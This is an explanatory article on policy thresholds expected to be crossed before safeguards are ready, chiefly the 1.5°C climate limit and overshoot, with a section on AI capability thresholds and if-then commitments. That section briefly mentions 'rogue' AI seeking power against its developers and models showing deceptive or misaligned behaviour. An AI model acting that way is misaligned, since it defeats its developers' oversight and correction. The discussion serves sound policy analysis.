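# Governing thresholds that are expected to be crossed before safeguards exist

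## What does it mean for a threshold to be crossed before safeguards exist?

In policy, a threshold is a stated level of some measure (temperature, computing power, the abilities of an AI model, the risk of an accident) at which a duty, a warning or a change of plan should take effect. Safeguards are the protections that keep harm acceptable beyond that level. The people who set a threshold usually expect safeguards to be working before it is crossed, but sometimes the people in charge know in advance that the safeguards will not be ready.

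In 2026, climate policy reached the point where a threshold was expected to be crossed before safeguards existed. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports that the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) called it "imminent and unavoidable" that average warming will pass 1.5°C, the limit in the Paris Agreement. "None of our plans are prepared for that," said Debra Roberts, a climate scientist and UNEP author, in The Irish Times' *Battle to halt global heating at 1.5 degrees is lost* (2026).

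The AI case took weeks rather than decades. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, grades dangerous abilities on a scale whose top level is "Critical". On 7 August 2026 the company wrote, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra had reached it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a model that, with the right tools, can find unknown security flaws and build ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with nobody guiding each step.

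### Four kinds of threshold

What follows from a crossing depends on what sort of line it was.

A tipping point is a physical threshold beyond which part of a system changes in a way that sustains itself and often cannot be undone. An ice sheet may have one. As it melts, its surface sinks into warmer air and melts faster, so the retreat can continue after warming stops. Once a tipping point is crossed, the change continues whatever governments decide afterwards. The rest of the climate does not necessarily follow, and people may not notice the crossing when it happens. Nobody chose where the threshold lies, and scientists can only estimate it.

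The 1.5°C figure is a negotiated limit. It is not "some magical climate cliff", as the climate scientist Andrew Weaver put it in PBS's *Global warming will exceed 1.5 degree limit, UN says*, and every tenth of a degree avoided still means less damage. According to UNEP's summary, which the website Desdemona Despair reprinted in *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), passing the limit "does not mark a single uniform state of risk". Each further fraction of a degree, and each further year, raises the chance of irreversible change in ice sheets, frozen ground, ocean currents and corals. One use of a negotiated limit is to keep some distance from tipping points that nobody can locate exactly.

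Crossing a negotiated limit means that governments have failed to do what they said they would, and that expected harm is higher than it would have been. Inger Andersen, who heads UNEP, told PBS that 1.5°C remains the goal but that the world must now approach it from above. This is called overshoot, which Newcastle University (2026) defines as temporarily exceeding a level and then returning below it. A negotiated limit also needs an agreed way of measuring. The year 2024 was reportedly 1.5°C warmer than pre-industrial times, but UNEP does not count that as crossing the limit, because it uses an average over decades.

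A legal trigger is different because crossing it need not be a failure. The European Union's AI Act classes a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" once its developer has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. These duties apply whether or not the model is dangerous, and a model below the threshold may be more dangerous than one above it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call training compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk and would use it only as a first filter to identify models that need closer study. A developer may cross a legal trigger before anyone knows how to perform the resulting duties well, including how to run the required evaluation properly.

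Thresholds based on capability or risk come closest to what people fear. A capability threshold is defined by something a model can do. A risk threshold is defined by how likely and how severe a harm may be, and older industries have used such figures for decades. Koessler and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Many industries set two thresholds in this way. Operators whose risk falls between them may continue operating, but must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing so would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

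Nobody can estimate AI risks nearly that precisely. Koessler and colleagues therefore advise companies to use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, and to base most decisions on the capability thresholds. But crossing a capability threshold shows only that a model can do something dangerous. Whether harm follows also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how capable they are, whether they can get access to it, and how well society has prepared. A risk estimate should already account for these factors, so if the estimate is reliable, crossing a risk threshold means that the expected harm is too great.

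What it means to cross a capability threshold depends on whether the definition includes safeguards. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defined the term for its 166 expert participants as covering both "model capabilities and adequate mitigations", and noted that other people use it for capability alone. Under the combined definition, a very dangerous model with excellent protections has not crossed the threshold, whereas under the narrower one it crosses as soon as it gains the capability. The narrower definition is the useful one for asking how far protections lag behind capabilities. The survey uses "red line" for a capability that is unacceptable whatever the protections.

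### If-then commitments and what they assume

The main attempt to tie capability thresholds to safeguards is the if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has capability X, which he calls a tripwire, protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development where necessary until they are.

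His main example is a model whose advice would give a malicious actor a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may release such a model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice. It may store the model only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal the weights, the numerical parameters that define the model. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy nor store the model.

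The promise is politically attractive because people who expect the capability next year and people who expect it never can both accept it. Sceptics expect it to require little beyond regular testing. It also helps developers plan, since a company that expects to reach the tripwire in N years knows when its security and misuse teams must be ready. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve developers had published safety policies as of December 2025. Nine of the policies set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development.

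But the plan assumes that the safeguards can be ready in N years. That is reasonable for a job of roughly known length, such as hiring guards or rebuilding a network, but much less so for unsolved research problems. Karnofsky acknowledges that getting models to refuse harmful requests reliably, without refusing nearly everything, was an open problem in 2024 with no guarantee of a solution by any particular date. Developers have made progress since. OpenAI reports that when testers tried to talk models past their cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That large gain still leaves about one request in twelve for other layers of protection to catch.

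The way people choose tripwires makes the difficulty worse. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) reserves if-then commitments for risks whose protections are costly, or need long preparation or even innovation, because a developer can apply a quick and cheap fix early. This is sensible, but it means the commitments cover exactly the safeguards whose completion dates are hardest to predict. For example, he says it is unclear how or when anyone will be able to reliably provide assurance against "rogue" AI, meaning models that seek power against their developers' wishes.

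Promising to delay a model until its safeguards are ready works only if the developer is willing to wait as long as the research takes, and if waiting keeps the capability out of the world. It will not do so for long if a competitor who made no such promise is close behind. Google DeepMind's framework, quoted in the Carnegie Endowment primer, said that a model "may reach evaluation thresholds before mitigations at appropriate levels are ready". Its answer was to put work on hold or to add further protocols, such as more precise early-warning tests, which are quite different remedies. Most of the experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues agreed that a company should disclose a breach, but they did not agree on what else it should do.

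The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* considers a hypothetical promise, made in 2020, to pause once AI models showed what looks like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. The post argues that models have now done this or nearly done it, and that nobody knows which protections should follow. The condition is loose and the author wrote it in hindsight, so the example is weak evidence about the commitments that companies really made. But it does show one way such commitments can fail, which is that the condition is met before anyone has worked out which protections it should trigger.

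### The unprotected period

The size of the problem can be put as a subtraction. The unprotected period is the time between the crossing of a threshold and the day adequate safeguards are working:

unprotected period = date safeguards are ready − date of crossing

If the result is negative, the safeguards came first and the period is zero. In an invented case, the safeguards need 18 months from today and the crossing is 10 months away. The table shows what happens if a developer or government delays the crossing by 3 months, finishes the safeguards 2 months early, or does both.

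| Invented case | Safeguards ready (month) | Crossing (month) | Unprotected period |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 18 | 10 | 8 months |
| Delay the crossing by 3 | 18 | 13 | 5 months |
| Speed the safeguards by 2 | 16 | 10 | 6 months |
| Both | 16 | 13 | 3 months |

Delaying the crossing by a month shortens the period without safeguards as much as finishing the safeguards a month earlier, so it makes sense to gain months wherever doing so is easier. This holds only while the two dates are independent. If the safeguards team can test its work only on the more capable model, then delaying that model by three months also delays the safeguards by three months, and the period without safeguards is still eight months.

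Uncertainty about the dates makes the expected unprotected period longer than a comparison of best guesses suggests. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that safeguards will be ready in month 14 and that the crossing is equally likely to come in month 6 or month 22. The average crossing date is also month 14, so a planner who compares averages sees no gap. But there is an even chance of an 8-month gap, and having safeguards early in the other case does not shorten it, so the expected unprotected period is 4 months. This is a reason to plan for the early end of the range, and it supports Karnofsky's suggestion of a buffer, under which the "then" applies as soon as tests suggest that the tripwire is near.

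Both dates are also less exact than the subtraction suggests. "Ready" is a judgement, and in Astra's case OpenAI made it about its own product. The starting date depends on the harm in question. Customers can misuse a model once the company releases it, but a model that takes unauthorised actions can do damage while still in development. OpenAI's policy reflects this by requiring safeguards during development for any model at the Critical level, even one the company never intends to release.

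### Three responses, and a word that means two things

The unprotected period can be shortened by delaying the crossing or by hastening the safeguards. A third response is to reduce the harm done in each unprotected month. If total harm is roughly the length of the period times the harm per month, then halving the monthly harm over eight months does as much good as cutting the period to four months. Reducing monthly harm is also the only response left once the threshold has been crossed and the safeguards cannot come any faster. OpenAI used all three responses with Astra. It delayed parts of the model's development and release, strengthened its protections, and at first opened the most advanced cyber functions only to a small group of testers.

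Prevention means delaying or stopping a crossing. It can still help a great deal after the threshold is crossed, depending on the kind of threshold. Cutting emissions after warming passes 1.5°C lowers the peak and shortens the overshoot. After one AI developer crosses a capability threshold, a second can still refrain from crossing it. Prevention can do little for an ice sheet already past its tipping point. Adaptation means changes in society that reduce the harm after a crossing, such as sea walls and heat plans for climate change and faster repair of software flaws for AI.

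Climate specialists use "mitigation" to mean prevention. When UNEP blames "decades of insufficient mitigation action" for the coming exceedance, it means that countries did not cut emissions enough. Emergency planners use the word for reducing the damage from a flood or earthquake they may be unable to stop. Its use in AI policy is closer to theirs, since the "risk mitigations" in an if-then commitment are protections around a capability that the model already has. "Mitigation came too late" therefore means in climate policy that the world will pass the limit, and in AI policy that the model was already dangerous when its protections were put in place.

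Residual harm is the harm that remains after prevention and adaptation, however the problem is described. The EU's AI Act applies a similar idea to a different class of product, "high-risk" AI systems, whose remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". This requirement presupposes that someone has the authority to judge the risk and is willing to find it unacceptable.

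## How did climate policy come to accept that 1.5°C would be exceeded?

Governments adopted the 1.5°C limit late, adding it to an older limit of 2°C. According to The Indian Express' *UNEP says 1.5°C ‘overshoot’ is now unavoidable*, the older figure came from William Nordhaus, a Yale economist, who suggested that warming of more than 2°C would push living conditions outside the range that human civilisation had experienced. Scientists and officials gradually organised climate policy around that number. Small island nations, some of which could disappear under rising seas, pushed for a lower limit, as New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ (2025), reports.

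The 1.5°C and 2°C limits both entered an international accord with the Cancun Agreements of 2010. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments agreed to hold warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. Dawn's *World will overshoot 1.5°C climate goal, UN says* gives estimates of how much the extra half-degree matters: 1.5°C of warming would destroy at least 70% of coral reefs and 2°C would destroy 99%, and the share of people exposed to extreme heat more than doubles between the two. But the Paris Agreement contains no instructions for what to do once warming has passed 1.5°C.

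The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, defined the limit more precisely in its special report *Global Warming of 1.5°C* (2018), which grouped computer-modelled pathways by how temperature changed. Policymakers came to treat the group with "no or limited overshoot" as meeting the goal. In these pathways, warming either stays below 1.5°C or exceeds it by less than about 0.1°C and returns below it by 2100. A small, temporary exceedance therefore already counted as success in 2018. Every pathway in the group also relied on removing carbon dioxide from the air, roughly 100 to 1,000 billion tonnes over the century. In 2026, UNEP declared this whole group of pathways lost, including those with a small overshoot.

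### Why recognition comes late

*The world is likely to exceed a key global warming target soon* (2025) explains that UNEP judges the 1.5°C limit by average temperatures over decades to smooth out random variation. Natural swings such as El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, push single years above or below the trend.

Measuring warming as an average of the past 20 years delays recognition that it has crossed 1.5°C. Suppose that warming rises steadily by 0.2°C a decade. The average then matches the temperature in the middle of the period, ten years ago. By the time it reaches 1.5°C, current warming is already about 1.7°C, which is the lower end of the range for the lowest peak UNEP now thinks possible. A government that waited for the completed average would learn of the crossing about a decade after it happened.

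Researchers can shorten the wait by inference. Two studies from February 2025, described in the Earth science magazine Eos, found that the world had probably already entered the 20-year period that will average more than 1.5°C. One of them, by Bevacqua and colleagues, found that for lower levels of warming the world had already passed, the first single year above each level fell within the first 20-year period whose average reached it. Forecasts also help, though five years is still a short period for judging a 20-year average. Climate Centre's *UN urges faster action* (2026) cites a World Meteorological Organization estimate from May 2026 of a 75% chance that the years 2026 to 2030 will average more than 1.5°C.

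The strongest evidence that 1.5°C would be exceeded comes from cumulative emissions rather than temperature measurements. CMCC's *Overshoot* explains that warming rises almost in proportion to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted, so each temperature limit implies a maximum total, known as a carbon budget. Balkan Green Energy News' *UNEP 1.5°C warming threshold to be exceeded within the next few years* (2026) puts the remaining budget for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C at 130 billion tonnes, or about three years of current emissions. If emissions fell in a straight line to zero, they would average half their present rate, and the budget would last about six years. This agrees with Anderson's *World Has No Realistic Path to Meet 1.5ºC Warming Target, UN Declares* (2026), which reports that carbon dioxide emissions would have to reach zero by 2031.

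The claim that exceeding 1.5°C is "unavoidable" is therefore partly a judgement about politics and engineering. It rests on the size of the carbon budget, which physics determines, and on the very safe prediction that people will not shut down the fossil-fuel economy in six years.

### How the official language changed

In 2023, some scientists described overshoot as close to inevitable in the annual review *10 New Insights in Climate Science*. In October 2024, UNEP still said publicly that the world could meet the 1.5°C goal, given "massive global mobilization". UNEP Copenhagen Climate Centre's *Nations must close huge emissions gap in new climate pledges* (2024) put the necessary emissions cuts at 42% by 2030 and 57% by 2035.

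A year later, UN statements were mixed. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* forecast that warming above 1.5°C "will happen, very likely within the next decade". Its lead author, Anne Olhoff, told reporters that deep cuts could delay the overshoot but that "we can no longer totally avoid it". Yet on its website that week, UNEP answered the question of whether warming could stay below 1.5°C with "Technically, yes", adding that the odds were slim. Simon Stiell, the head of UN Climate Change, said during 2025 that the target was "within reach".

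In November 2025 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called overshoot inevitable but described 1.5°C by the end of the century as still within reach, according to allAfrica's *UNEP Warns 1.5°c Overshoot Now Inevitable As World Misses Paris Climate Targets* (2025). These statements conflict less than they seem to, because "within reach" had come to mean returning to 1.5°C after exceeding it, rather than staying below it as it once had.

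Until September 2026, UNEP treated staying below 1.5°C as unlikely rather than impossible, according to Eos. It abandoned that ambiguity on 2 September with *Limiting Overshoot*. The report's central claim, quoted in Argus Media's *World to exceed 1.5°C rise in 'next few years'* (2026), is that the policy challenge "has shifted from avoiding overshoot to navigating it". UNEP's press release, reprinted in LMD's *UNEP* (2026), recommended a pathway of "overshoot, peak and decline" as the best remaining option. The *Emissions Gap Report 2026* followed on 21 October.

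*UNEP says emissions must nearly halve by 2035 to limit global warming* (2026) is based on a Guardian interview in which Inger Andersen, UNEP's director, explained the change. UNEP used to say that a herculean effort could still keep warming within the limit. "We procrastinated, and now we are saying this window has closed," Andersen said. UNEP lagged behind the scientists in good part because for years it had addressed whether the limit was still possible, and almost any target is possible with enough effort. Planners preparing for the 2030s needed to know whether anyone expected that effort to be made.

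### The October figures

Warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C around mid-century in the pathway with the lowest overshoot that UNEP still considers achievable. This pathway has a 66% chance of keeping the peak within that range and about a 50% chance of returning warming to 1.5°C or below by 2100. The table compares the emissions cuts it requires with those countries have promised for 2030 and 2035, using percentages that Mail & Guardian reports. The amounts in tonnes are calculated from UNEP's estimate that the world emitted 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, counting all greenhouse gases by their warming effect.

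| Year | Cut required, from 2025 level | Emissions that year (billion tonnes) | Cut if countries keep their pledges | Emissions that year (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 18% | 48 | 5–8% | 54–55 |
| 2035 | 45% | 32 | 11–15% | 50–52 |
| 2040 | 69% | 18 | – | – |

ETV Bharat's *World Must Cut Greenhouse Gas Emissions 45% By 2035* (2026) reports that emissions must now fall by 5.7% a year until 2035, compared with about 5% in the IPCC's earlier pathways. The pace has risen even though the required cut for 2035 was 55% in the report's 2025 edition and is now 45%, because the older figure used 2019 as its base year and belonged to a pathway that stayed much closer to 1.5°C. Scientists at the Potsdam Institute, who led two of the report's chapters, say in Common Dreams' *'We Must Pull Out All the Stops'* that the world would have to close nearly all its coal-fired power stations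 by 2040.

Current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100. Fully delivering the pledges would limit it to 2.6°C, and also meeting long-term net-zero targets would limit it to about 2.1°C. The October figures give less reason for hope than some coverage of the September report, which described a peak of 1.8°C as the result of carrying out existing promises. The best pathway requires cuts by 2035 at least three times as large as those promised.

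The gap between what countries have pledged and what their policies will achieve appeared to narrow, but largely because the United States left the Paris Agreement and UNEP stopped counting the US pledge.

### Peak, duration and return

UNEP has replaced the pass-or-fail test of staying below 1.5°C with three questions: how high warming peaks, how long it stays above 1.5°C, and whether it falls back below that level.

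The damage from exceeding 1.5°C depends on both how high warming peaks and how long it stays above the limit. Corals die in marine heatwaves, so their survival depends heavily on the peak. Oceans and ice sheets respond over centuries, so sea level also depends on how long the extra heat lasts. In one hypothetical pathway, warming peaks at 1.7°C and stays above 1.5°C for 80 years. In another, it peaks at 1.9°C but returns to 1.5°C after 40 years. If temperature rises and falls in straight lines, the average excess is half the peak excess, and both pathways accumulate 8 degree-years above 1.5°C. The eventual effect on sea level might be similar, while reefs would probably do worse under the hotter, shorter pathway. According to Euronews (2025), scientists do not know whether a longer period above 1.5°C or a higher peak is more dangerous.

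Replacing one test with three quantities makes governments harder to hold to account. A limit gives a number they can be shown to have missed, but "as low as possible, for as short a time as possible" does not. The New Indian Express' *How can the world limit warming beyond 1.5°C?* reports that UNEP wants the peak kept below 2°C if possible, but countries had already agreed to that in Paris. The percentages for 2030, 2035 and 2040 come closest to a usable test for politicians now in office, because nobody will know the peak for decades and the return, if it happens, will be achieved mostly by people not yet born.

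### How safe is it to assume a return?

The word "overshoot" implies that temperatures will later come back down. Carl-Friedrich Schleussner, a climate scientist at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, stressed at a conference covered by Carbon Brief that not every pathway past 1.5°C is an overshoot pathway.

*Overconfidence in climate overshoot* (Schleussner, Ganti and colleagues, 2024) argues that people rely too readily on temperatures falling back after they exceed 1.5°C. The climate may respond to emissions more strongly than central estimates suggest, in which case temperatures would peak higher and could keep rising even after net emissions reached zero. To insure against that, the world would need the capacity to remove several hundred billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, but technical, economic and environmental constraints may prevent it from being built.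 The paper concludes that nobody can be confident of temperatures falling on the expected schedule. It still favours trying to lower them, because falling temperatures would mean less ice loss and sea-level rise in the long run than stable ones.

UNEP's own numbers support much of this objection. Its best pathway requires removing and permanently storing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide this century, equal to eight years of emissions at the 2024 rate. Planting trees removes some carbon, and machines can filter it from the air, but the machines are nowhere near the necessary scale. UNEP acknowledges that removing this much may not be achievable.

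Even removing 320 billion tonnes would not be enough to bring warming back to 1.5°C. UNEP estimates that 200 billion tonnes of emissions raise peak warming by about 0.1°C. If removing a tonne lowers the temperature as much as emitting one raises it, removing 320 billion tonnes would lower it by 0.16°C, less than the 0.2–0.3°C needed to return from the peak to 1.5°C. Some of the removal would also only offset emissions that are hard to eliminate, such as those from farming. The rest of the cooling would have to come from elsewhere, probably in large part from cuts in methane, which leaves the air within a decade or so.

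The 50% chance of return applies only if governments make all the cuts in the table and the removal goes ahead. If we generously put the chance of that at one in five, and assume that slower cuts would not bring warming back down by 2100, the chance of a return this century is one in ten. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that UNEP describes reversal as "theoretically possible", which seems about right.

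### What does not come back with the temperature

Returning to 1.5°C would not undo the damage done by exceeding it. Imperial College London's *Dangerous overshoot of 1.5°C warming threshold must be limited* explains that sea level will stay above today's for thousands of years however quickly temperatures decline, and that glaciers will keep shrinking for centuries after temperatures stabilise. The deep ocean warms slowly and keeps expanding long after the air has stopped warming. Once melting has lowered an ice sheet's surface into warmer air, the ice sheet needs a colder climate to regrow than the one in which it began to shrink. Reefs might recover over a long time if enough coral survived the peak in temperature, but extinct species will not return.

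Time spent above 1.5°C adds to the risk of crossing tipping points. According to allAfrica's *UN Warns World Is Heading Past 1.5°c*, the ones that most concern UNEP are the collapse of major ice sheets, the decline of the Amazon rainforest and the disruption of the Atlantic currents that help regulate the climate. Andy Reisinger, a New Zealand climate scientist, told RNZ that scientists are very confident that some tipping points exist and are irreversible. Because the exact thresholds are unknown, nobody can say precisely how risky it is to plan for a peak of 1.8°C, and a later return to 1.5°C may come too late to avoid crossing one.

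Lowering peak warming is therefore worth more than promising to remove carbon faster after the peak, because removing carbon in 2080 does not undo the damage it caused in the preceding decades. UNEP reaches the same conclusion and insists that removal must supplement emissions cuts, not replace them.

### What the law still requires

The 1.5°C limit gained legal weight when the world was about to exceed it. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, issued *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change*, an advisory opinion requested by the General Assembly. The court found that 1.5°C had become the Paris Agreement's primary temperature goal because the agreement's members had repeatedly endorsed that figure in later decisions. It also found that each country's pledge must represent its highest possible ambition and contribute adequately to the goal, and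 that the country must make a serious effort to fulfil it.

An advisory opinion is not directly binding, although other courts may rely on it. Crossing 1.5°C does not by itself put any particular country in breach, because the global temperature depends on all countries' emissions, while these duties mostly concern each country's own conduct. A claimant would have to show that a government's efforts fell short. But nothing in the opinion makes the goal lapse once warming exceeds it, and UNEP continues to call 1.5°C the "central benchmark for climate ambition". The judges also found duties to protect the climate in customary international law, which applies to countries outside the Paris Agreement, now including the United States.

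### What governments disputed in Antalya

In November 2026 nearly 200 countries met in Antalya, Türkiye, for COP31, the annual UN climate conference. The Turkish and Australian presidencies proposed a joint political statement, the Antalya Pact. In the last draft, they acknowledged that temperatures would overshoot 1.5°C and that countries needed to limit the size and length of the overshoot (Mail & Guardian, *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen*, 2026). The text failed two days after the conference was due to end. According to Hindustan Times' *No deal*, COP31 was the first COP since Copenhagen in 2009 that failed to adopt its main political decision.

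The COP31 text failed mainly because countries disagreed over fossil fuels, not because it admitted that 1.5°C would be exceeded. More than 130 countries wanted to repeat the commitment, made in Dubai in 2023, to move away from fossil fuels, and Saudi Arabia and Russia resisted. *EU, Russia and Arab states derail COP31 talks* (Dinakar, 2026) reports that the presidencies' first draft included a fossil-fuel phase-out, but that the words "fossil fuels" were gone by the third. The European Union, the United Kingdom, Panama and the Marshall Islands were among those that refused to accept the third draft.

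Another argument was over the draft's goal of expanding carbon capture to billions of tonnes by 2035, according to Down To Earth's *COP31 ends with no major deal*. Carbon capture usually means trapping carbon dioxide at a power station or factory before it escapes. That can reduce new emissions, but lowering the temperature requires taking carbon dioxide back out of the air. The EU objected that the emphasis on capture might suggest that countries could use it in place of cutting emissions.

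India's representative, speaking for a group of developing countries that included China and Saudi Arabia, asked whose emissions had exhausted the carbon budget. The draft stated that past emissions accounted for at least four-fifths of the budget for 1.5°C but did not attribute them to anyone. India and China were nonetheless willing to accept the text. Delegates also fought over money for poorer countries, and they disagree about how much this mattered. The EU's climate commissioner, Wopke Hoekstra, said that the conference "did not fail over climate finance", while officials from African and least developed countries accused the EU of arriving with no intention of honouring its earlier promises.

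This dispute was likely to intensify once the goal became returning to 1.5°C after exceeding it. When the goal was to stay below the limit, countries argued over how to divide the remaining carbon budget. Returning to it also means paying to remove carbon already emitted, and a country's past emissions are an obvious basis for deciding its share of the cost.

1news.az's *COP31 climate talks in Antalya collapse without agreement* describes the Antalya draft as the first to acknowledge that warming was on course to exceed 1.5°C. At most, the firmer wording was new, because the final draft at COP30 in Brazil a year earlier had already referred to a "likelihood" of temporary overshoot, according to Hindustan Times' *Negotiators in last-ditch bid for climate deal*. The decision that countries adopted at COP30, which COP Universities Alliance quotes, commits them to limit "both the magnitude and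 the duration of any temperature overshoot". That commitment still stands after the collapse in Antalya, but it sets no figure for magnitude or duration and does not settle who will pay for the return to 1.5°C.

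## How should the public be told that a limit will be exceeded?

Officials who expect the world to exceed a limit must decide what to tell the public. Officials, scientists and campaigners have used four messages about the 1.5°C limit: it is still within reach; it is dead; the world will exceed it but must come back to it; and every fraction of a degree counts, so the limit itself matters less.

### Four messages about 1.5°C

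PBS reports that UN officials long maintained that the 1.5°C goal was within reach even as experts said it was not. One likely reason is fear of despair, since people may not make sacrifices for a goal they think is lost. Pahle (2024), in *Attitudes to climate policy in response to international cooperation failures*, asked whether this fear was why officials had stressed the successes of the 2023 climate summit in Dubai, and whether the praise might distract people from looking for bigger solutions.

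Others want officials to say plainly that 1.5°C is dead. Two writers for the environmental website Resilience hoped the failure would make climate professionals question their methods. They feared people would otherwise decide that 1.5°C had always been impossible, and then pursue 2°C with the tactics that had just failed. News coverage can also reduce a more hopeful message to this one. The Irish Times reported UNEP's September announcement under a headline calling the battle "lost", although the article explained the plan to bring temperatures back down.

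UNEP says that the world will exceed 1.5°C but must keep it as the goal and approach it "from above". Mirey Atallah, who coordinated the September report, told Positive News, in *We're likely to breach 1.5C*, that "mindsets" would have to change along with decisions and science. In October, António Guterres said, "Overshoot is not surrender" (The Brussels Times, 2026). People who favour this message worry about what large emitters would do if the goal were abandoned. Small island nations have urged wealthier countries not to give it up (RTHK, 2026). In Palmer (2026), *The hard road back from overshoot*, Carl-Friedrich Schleussner calls 1.5°C "a legal and ethical imperative" and says overshoot makes it more urgent.

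The word "overshoot" can mislead the public. Palmer reports that Jim Skea, the IPCC chair, warned a scientific conference that lay people may reasonably take it to mean exceeding a level "without any notion of returning". Phillips (2025), in *We're on Track to Overshoot 1.5°C of Global Warming*, illustrates the everyday sense with a basketball shot that overshoots and misses. Specialists, unlike the public, understand the word to include a promise of return, which governments will probably not keep, on UNEP's figures. The phrase "exceed, then try to return" is clumsier but harder to misunderstand.

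The message that every increment of warming counts has the advantage of being as true at 1.9°C as at 1.4°C. Some people who use it care little about the limit. SRM360, a website about cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight, describes 1.5°C as "largely an arbitrary threshold", though it acknowledges particular risks beyond it. A communications specialist named Marshall told Fast Company Middle East that the figure does not motivate people, and that goals about pollution would mean more to them. But with increments alone, there is no point at which a government has clearly failed. The two ideas work better together, because governments then have a target and people can understand why a small miss is better than a large one.

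### Shifting assumptions and false deadlines

In *Climate advisers must maintain integrity*, Geden (2015) described how experts can keep presenting a target, in this case 2°C, as achievable while the world moves further from meeting it. In 2007 the IPCC stated that emissions had to peak by 2015 to keep warming within 2°C. In 2014 its next assessment treated 2030 emissions above the level at the time as still compatible with 2°C, provided that they then fell by 6% a year. Advisers had earlier assumed that cuts of more than 3% a year were not feasible. UNEP had likewise moved the date for closing its emissions gap from 2020 to 2030.

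Economists showed the warming limit could still be met by assuming that people would remove carbon from the air after 2050. Most models relied on growing energy crops, burning them and burying the carbon, which would need 500 million hectares of land, one and a half times the area of India. This assumption sometimes doubled the amount of carbon that the world could still emit. Geden thought that advisers accepted it because they felt they had to be pragmatic or be ignored. He called the familiar claim that time is running out but we can still make it "scientific nonsense", and warned that advisers who would not say so were squandering public trust.

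Stefan Rahmstorf, a climatologist at the Potsdam Institute, objected that Geden's claim "simply disagrees with what most scientific assessments have shown". A reader posted his remark beneath von Storch's *Geden in nature* (2015), a blog post that sided with Geden. The two men were partly addressing different questions. The assessments did contain pathways that met the target, but Geden's complaint was that their assumptions had become less plausible each year. UNEP's later statements on 1.5°C fit his account well, since it kept calling the target technically possible until 2025. But Geden did not measure the trust that he thought advisers were losing.

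Geden also co-wrote *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019), which criticises the seemingly opposite mistake of naming a date after which it is too late. The paper traces the date back to 1992, when governments promised to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate. Scientists and officials turned that promise into a temperature limit, then into a carbon budget, and finally into the time left before the budget runs out. In 2018 the IPCC estimated that warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052, or in 12 to 34 years, if it continued at the same rate. News outlets used the earliest year in headlines saying that the world had 12 years to avoid catastrophe.

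Asayama and colleagues expect such deadlines to backfire. People who expect disaster at the deadline may dismiss climate science when the date passes without one. Politicians may also be tempted to extend the deadline instead of meeting it. They can do so by allowing overshoot and counting the carbon budget from the later date on which temperatures return to the limit. They could also use solar geoengineering, which would hold the temperature down by reflecting sunlight while emissions continued. In the worst case, politicians could use talk of an emergency to justify authoritarian government.

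Eight years later, the timing in the "12 years" headline looks more accurate than its critics might have expected. UNEP now expects the world to pass 1.5°C within a few years, close to the early end of the IPCC's range. But the headline wrongly implied that catastrophe would begin when the 12 years ended and could be avoided until then.

Something similar happened with an earlier deadline. In a 2017 *Nature* essay, "Three years to safeguard our climate", seven prominent figures in climate policy warned that the Paris goals would become almost unattainable if emissions kept rising, or even stayed level, after 2020. When the three years ended, Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) asked, "Now what?" The warning has proved correct for 1.5°C. But nothing visible happened in the summer of 2020, and anyone who remembered the deadline could reasonably have concluded that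 the experts were wrong or that all was lost.

Geden's two arguments are compatible. Advisers can admit that a target is out of reach without claiming that everything is lost once the world exceeds it. To do so, they have to give a date range for when that will happen and separately describe what changes afterward.

### Does admitting failure make people give up?

Joeri Rogelj, a climate scientist at Imperial College London and a co-author of UNEP's September report, made the best-known defence of keeping the goal. Writing for Project Syndicate before UNEP's announcement, he put the odds against staying below 1.5°C at seven to one even if governments met all their pledges. But he rejected the view that the target was "deader than a doornail" and insisted that "1.5°C will never die". He argues that the limit marks a level of risk that many governments have judged unacceptable, and that this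 risk and countries' duties under the Paris Agreement remain after the world exceeds it. Exceeding the limit makes faster emissions cuts more important, because they determine how far past it the world goes.

This is a good argument for keeping the goal, but it would apply equally at 1.6°C or 2.5°C. The public therefore also needs figures that show how badly governments are doing, such as Rogelj's estimate that each five-year delay in cutting emissions adds at least a tenth of a degree to peak warming.

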